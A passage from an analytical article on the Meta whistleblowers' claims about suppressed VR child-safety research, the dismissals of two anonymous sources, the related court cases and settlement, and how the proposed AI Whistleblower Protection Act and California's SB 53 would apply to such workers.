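Rudeness accounts for much of the 44 percent figure. The figures on sexual advances are more worrying. None of these figures measures harm to children, because Sattizahn did not break the results down by age. According to WRTV, Savage testified that bullying, sexual assault and requests for nude photographs were not uncommon for children in VR, and that Meta knew. She was well placed to know what researchers had seen, but "not uncommon" is not a rate, and the whistleblowers complain that Meta prevented the research that could have produced one.

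Meta called the claims "nonsense". Lever said the examples had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022.

Sattizahn answered that the six had never alleged a blanket ban, and that they had carried out many of those studies themselves. He is right that the number of approved studies does not refute a claim about what lawyers removed from them. But Meta has a point about selection, because the six chose which documents to hand over, and outsiders cannot tell from those documents how often lawyers intervened across the company. Meta could largely settle the question by giving independent researchers the 180 studies, with the drafts and the lawyers' comments.

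### The two dismissals

DeFriez and Sevedge kept working at Meta and helping Senate staff anonymously. The main public account of their dismissals is a letter dated 1 July 2026 from their lawyers to the leaders of the Judiciary Committee, and it gives only their side. Grassley (2026) attached it to his own letter to Meta.

In September 2025, DeFriez shared the Post's article on Meta's internal platform. Human resources staff quickly deleted the post. When he complained, his manager told him they had apparently been monitoring him for seven months because of his complaints about internal censorship. He then took medical leave. After he returned in early January 2026, his manager told him to do no additional work. On 13 January, Meta gave him notice, effective 20 March, saying that a reorganisation had eliminated his role. As far as he knew, nobody else on his team lost their job.

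Meta dismissed Sevedge on 20 May 2026, the day he was due to travel for a research project. His lawyers write that his supervisor did not know about the dismissal beforehand, and that he too was the only person on his team to be dismissed. Both men had consistently received excellent performance reviews, according to the letter.

To prove retaliation for reporting to Congress, they would normally need to show that Meta knew or suspected who Charlie and Delta were. Their lawyers describe several ways in which it could have found out:

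- The committee published the men's declarations, which described their jobs and their history of raising concerns.
- The Post quoted a 2023 message to DeFriez word for word, and gave Meta the original when asking for comment.
- Meta learned the titles of documents that the men had given the committee.
- Meta's systems record which employees open which files.
- Meta put codes unique to each employee on some documents, and at least one document that went to the committee carried such a code.

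The lawyers add that Meta could remotely switch on employees' computer cameras, but do not allege that it did so to either man. Much of the exposure came from Congress and the press as they tried to use the evidence. On 11 March 2026, for example, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) sent Meta a list of document titles obtained from whistleblowers and asked for the records. The request came two months after DeFriez received notice, so it cannot explain his dismissal, but it came ten weeks before Sevedge's.

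Meta wanted to identify the anonymous employees. In November 2025, it sent Sattizahn questions about their identities, and a court upheld his objection to answering. In February 2026, it tried to make him confirm who Charlie and Delta were while cross-examining him in New Mexico. Companies in litigation often have legitimate reasons to ask who is behind the evidence against them. The request for confirmation suggests that Meta already had suspects but was still not certain a month after it gave DeFriez notice.

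The monitoring of DeFriez complicates his case. If it had lasted seven months by the autumn of 2025, it probably began before the disclosure of 14 May. Meta could argue that it saw him as an internal critic and did not know he was talking to the Senate. That argument might not succeed, because Sarbanes-Oxley also covers internal complaints, though complaints about deleted posts may not qualify as reports of fraud.

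Meta could not defeat a claim under that law just by calling the dismissals a reorganisation, either. An employee has to show that protected reporting contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Meta would need to explain why its reorganisations removed one person from each of two teams, and why both people were secret sources for the same committee. This could be a coincidence at a company of Meta's size, but the circumstances are suspicious enough to require a documented explanation.

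Grassley's letter of 22 July 2026 named DeFriez and Sevedge, who had decided to go public. He asked whether Meta had a policy of retaliating against whistleblowers, how it otherwise explained the dismissals, and whether it had ever dismissed anyone for giving information to Congress. He also asked about Wynn-Williams's surveillance claim and a report in The Verge that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had told staff that leaks made the company less likely to change. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) contains the full list of questions.

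Grassley wanted answers by early August, but Meta does not appear to have replied publicly. Neither man is publicly known to have filed a retaliation claim. The 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint had passed for both by mid-November 2026. Dodd-Frank allows them several years if their SEC filing qualifies.

### The evidence in court

New Mexico's attorney general had sued Meta for misleading the public about the risks to children on its platforms and for failing to protect them from predators. Sattizahn testified at the trial in February 2026. He told the jury that a company lawyer was present at every stage of his research and had final say over how he conducted it, according to MLex (2026). In March the jury found against Meta and set a penalty of $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to address harm to teenagers' mental health, bringing the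 total to $942 million.

It is hard to say how much Sattizahn contributed to the verdict. The jury found that the company had misled consumers and endangered children, but did not decide whether Meta's lawyers had suppressed VR research. In a separate Los Angeles case, a judge restricted what Sattizahn could say, and he did not testify. That jury still found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms. At Tennessee's trial on 11 August, Sattizahn said he had begun downloading documents for Congress while in his hotel room on the German trip.

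A week later, a larger trial opened in federal court in Oakland, California, where 29 states accused Meta of illegally collecting data from children under 13. Four of them also accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive. Meta tried to keep the whistleblower Arturo Béjar from testifying. Béjar, a former engineering director who was not one of the six researchers, had deleted Signal messages. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the request a "Hail Mary" attempt to remove a strong witness, according to OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). But she warned that she might let jurors draw an unfavourable conclusion from the deletions, according to Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026). Béjar then testified that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children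 under 13, Fortune (2026) reported.

The fight over Sattizahn was about attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep legal advice confidential. Meta wanted an order barring him from discussing its lawyers' communications. On 21 August, Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude them all, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is usually giving business advice, which is not privileged. Even if an instruction to change a report is privileged, a researcher may be able to describe the original version. This reasoning helps other researchers in the same position, because a company could otherwise hide changes to a study by having a lawyer order them.

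She also set limits that weaken Sattizahn as a witness. She said he had not been senior enough to make claims about Meta's policies in general and would have to stick to specific incidents. She doubted that VR research was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram.

Five days later, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and that about $5 billion of the sum is not guaranteed. The judge approved the deal the same day but raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The settlement ended the states' COPPA claims without a verdict on what Meta knew about its youngest users.

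Some of the settlement's terms address problems that the six described. Meta must use robust measures to detect users under 18 and remove those under 13, which makes it harder for the company to remain ignorant of users' ages. An independent auditor will have wide access to company information and may take concerns to the attorneys general. A court order will also forbid misleading statements about safety features. But the terms in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) concern Facebook and Instagram, not VR headsets, and do not protect employees who report the company's research findings.

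## The case for a law to protect tech and AI insiders

Unlike Meta's settlement, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect some workers who warn officials about serious dangers from artificial intelligence, even when nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. Three of the six sponsors, Grassley, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have also pressed Meta over its whistleblowers. But the bill covers only AI, not technology companies in general, which limits what it could have done in the Meta cases.

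### Who has campaigned for the bill

The campaign grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad promises of silence or lose shares they had already earned, according to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

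The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group unconnected with Whistleblower Aid, has been the bill's most visible champion. Its campaign page, *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, asks readers to write to their senators. According to Senator Grassley's office, the Center and 21 other groups sent a letter of support in June 2025 to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee handles the bill.

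Whistleblower Aid did not sign that letter, and it is not among the six endorsers Senator Coons's office named in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In December 2025 the Center headed another letter that backed the bill, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which Whistleblower Aid did not sign either. Libby Liu, John Tye and Andrew Bakaj do not appear to have taken public positions on the bill.

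This does not mean that the firm opposes the bill. But an organisation can both represent whistleblowers and lobby, as the Government Accountability Project does, and that group signed both letters. Whistleblower Aid's home page offers help in reporting "government & corporate lawbreaking", which is narrower than what the bill would protect. The firm has contributed to the argument through its cases, and its client Frances Haugen made the clearest request for new legislation.

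### What the bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Their employer need not be an AI company, so a nurse could use the law to report a hospital's diagnostic software. Workers could report:

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, whether to people's safety, their health or the country's security
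- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

The bill calls the first two "AI violations" and the last an "AI security vulnerability". The clause about dangers is the main change from existing law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. It is unclear whether this is illegal, so an employee who told the government might have no protection today, but would under the bill.

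The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a worker who "reasonably believes" that there is a violation or vulnerability, so workers would not have to prove that they were right. Supporters often call this test good faith, as Luskin does in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, but good faith only requires honesty. A reasonable belief also needs some basis in what the worker knows, so an engineer who sincerely believed, without any basis, that a chatbot was about to seize power would not qualify.

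The report may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Helping an official investigation is also protected, but telling a journalist is not.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could then go to federal court, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

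The bill allows years to file a lawsuit, but a worker must first complain to the Labor Department under a procedure borrowed from an aviation safety law, which gives people 90 days to do so. The bill does not set a longer period, so a worker who waited four months might lose the right to sue.

### Progress in Congress

The Senate bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview*. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, lists no action after introduction for the House version from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu.

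Its supporters have therefore turned to other bills. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower provisions. As far as is publicly known, none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

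Whistleblower protection could also become part of a larger deal. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. The National Whistleblower Center and its allies had rejected such a trade the previous December, arguing that a right to report violations is of little use if Congress abolishes the laws that companies might violate. Their argument is persuasive for reports of lawbreaking, but the clause about dangers would work without any other AI law.

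Not all supporters treat the issue as urgent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the bill's original endorsers, joined other groups in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. The groups' minimum demands included binding safety standards and independent evaluations. They listed whistleblower protections only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention" (ARI, 2026).

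### California's narrower law

California already has such a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared it with the federal bill, finds it too narrow. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of the act or dangers that amount to a "catastrophic risk".

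SB 53 sets a high threshold for "catastrophic risk". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Gantt gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot fosters emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. That is a serious danger to public health, but probably not a catastrophic risk under the law. Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack model might not qualify either, because they put the likely damage at tens of millions of dollars.

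The critics are right about the threshold, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53's modest scope may have helped it politically. According to LawAI, some prominent opponents of an earlier, vetoed AI safety bill approved of SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

In the paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues call the civil penalties in state laws "wholly insufficient" for companies as rich as the AI developers. The federal bill has none, and an employer that lost a case would pay only the worker. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation.

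### The bill applied to the Meta cases

None of the Meta whistleblowers described earlier would clearly qualify under SB 53, since they did not work on catastrophic risks from AI models. The federal bill is broader. The table is written as if that bill had been in force throughout.

| Test | Haugen | Wynn-Williams | DeFriez and Sevedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered worker? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report about AI? | Probably, on ranking and recommendations | Uncertain | Doubtful |
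| Protected recipient? | SEC and Congress, but not the press | SEC, Justice Department and Congress, but not readers of her book | Congress, SEC and FTC |
| Retaliation to remedy? | None known | Only if Meta acted because of her reports to officials | Yes, if they can prove the link |

The bill would best fit Haugen's case. Facebook used machine learning to decide what users saw, and its own research linked Instagram to suicidal thoughts in some girls. Under the bill, her lawyers could have reported this as a danger to public health without having to explain why it mattered to shareholders. The allegations about inflated audience figures have much less to do with AI.

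The bill's definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, and Facebook could have replied that Instagram is such a product. Haugen could have answered that the definition of AI separately includes machine learning techniques, without that exclusion. Facebook could also have questioned whether copying tens of thousands of files was a "lawful act", which the bill requires but does not define.

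Wynn-Williams would have a harder time qualifying for protection. Giving a foreign government access to user data is not in itself a danger from AI. She also told the Senate that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on artificial intelligence, and reporting that might count as raising a national security concern. The briefings are less clearly a security vulnerability, because she described deliberate acts rather than a lapse.

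Even if her subject qualified, the bill would not protect her book. Facebook dismissed her years before she went to the SEC, so the dismissal cannot have been retaliation for that report. The bill also forbids retaliation after employment ends, but Meta began the arbitration two days after Macmillan announced the book and would argue that it was responding to the book. She would gain the narrower right to tell individual members of Congress about an AI violation, even informally, despite her severance agreement. That right would not cover disclosures to British or European legislators.

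If Meta dismissed Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge for helping the Senate, they suffered the kind of treatment the bill is meant to prevent. They reported to the right people, and the law would entitle them to double back pay if they won. Their difficulty would be showing that what they reported concerned AI. When an adult propositions a child in virtual reality, the danger comes from the adult, even if the headset uses machine learning to track the child's hands. Their lawyers could rely on the words "committed during" in the clause on federal violations and argue that Meta broke children's privacy law while deploying AI. Read literally, that phrase could cover almost any offence at a technology company, so a court might well look for a closer connection between the offence and the AI.

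The bill would therefore be least certain to help the two people who most obviously need it. Congress could fix this by protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers from any technology product, but that law would be much broader, and the bill's focus on AI is probably part of its appeal to both parties.

### Objections to the bill

The bill's vaguest phrase, "failure to appropriately respond," may hurt whistleblowers more than companies. Courts have spent decades interpreting "substantial and specific danger," which comes from the law that protects federal employees, but they have no such history with this phrase. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and claim that the worker had nothing to report, so they want Congress to delete the phrase. The bill requires only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, so they overstate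 the problem when they write that a worker would have to establish that it was. But a worker deciding whether to risk a career would still have to guess how a court might read the phrase, and deleting it would do little harm.

Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill protects only reports made to officials or inside the company, so it does not allow anyone to give technical secrets to a competitor. They accept that this compromise probably leaves out disclosures to the media and watchdog groups. Yet the December 2025 letter's "prime example" of useful disclosure in AI was Meta's internal guidelines allowing chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. Those guidelines became public through documents disclosed to the media, and the bill would not protect a worker who made such a disclosure.

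Gitau and colleagues would protect workers who go public, but only when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They concede that this would be unprecedented in the United States. It would also weaken the reply to the trade-secrets objection, because a company cannot make a published secret confidential again. An exception for imminent danger seems easier to defend than one for a worker who expects officials to do nothing.

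Sarbanes-Oxley and many state laws already provide some of the bill's protections, as Bloomberg Government notes in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. But the overlap is mostly in protection for people who report illegal conduct, so the bill would add the most protection for those who report dangers that break no law.

Bullock and Arnold argue that the bill would cost companies little because it imposes no affirmative duties. A company does not have to test a model or delay a release, and it complies by not punishing whistleblowers. This is mostly right, though companies would still have to defend lawsuits and document their reasons for dismissing anyone who had raised a concern. The argument applies to the bill as introduced, and some of the proposed amendments would cost companies more. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation when an employer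 acts against a worker within 90 days of a report, and they want prison sentences for managers who retaliate deliberately.

### Contracts that keep people quiet

The bill would stop companies from enforcing a promise of silence against an employee who makes a protected report, but companies could still ask for one. Sayidali and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because an employee who does not know that a clause is void may obey it. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that broad NDAs deter people from reporting even when they are unenforceable. The SEC treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself. In the 2024 fiscal year, it brought a record number of these cases, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would put the risk on the company that writes the clause.

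AI companies can also use pay to pressure employees. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with roughly half of it in equity. Employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares until the company arranges a sale. The bill provides double back pay but does not specify whether that includes shares a worker had not yet fully earned. Courts have disagreed about similar claims, so Congress should specify this in the bill.

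The bill would not protect some of the people best placed to find dangers. It defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, which leaves out unpaid academics and volunteers who test models. Researchers at outside evaluation organisations may also be unprotected, because their own employer pays them but the AI developer controls their access. A developer that disliked their findings could end that access.

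Wynn-Williams spoke about contracts in her Orwell Lecture. Unable to discuss her book, she began with the memory hole in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the slot where officials drop inconvenient documents to be burned. Maitlis reported her saying that to make one today, "an employment contract will do". She described a dispute with a powerful company as "one person against a building full of lawyers", according to Political Quarterly, and told the audience she was scared even to be speaking.

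According to Maitlis, the lecture also brought up technology employees who learn things that terrify them. From January 2027, Britain will ban NDAs that cover up harassment or discrimination, but the ban leaves open what happens to an AI engineer who sees an apparent threat to humanity and wants to warn the outside world. Under the American bill, the engineer could safely tell a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress. If none of them acted and the engineer then went to a newspaper, the bill would not stop the company from enforcing the contract.
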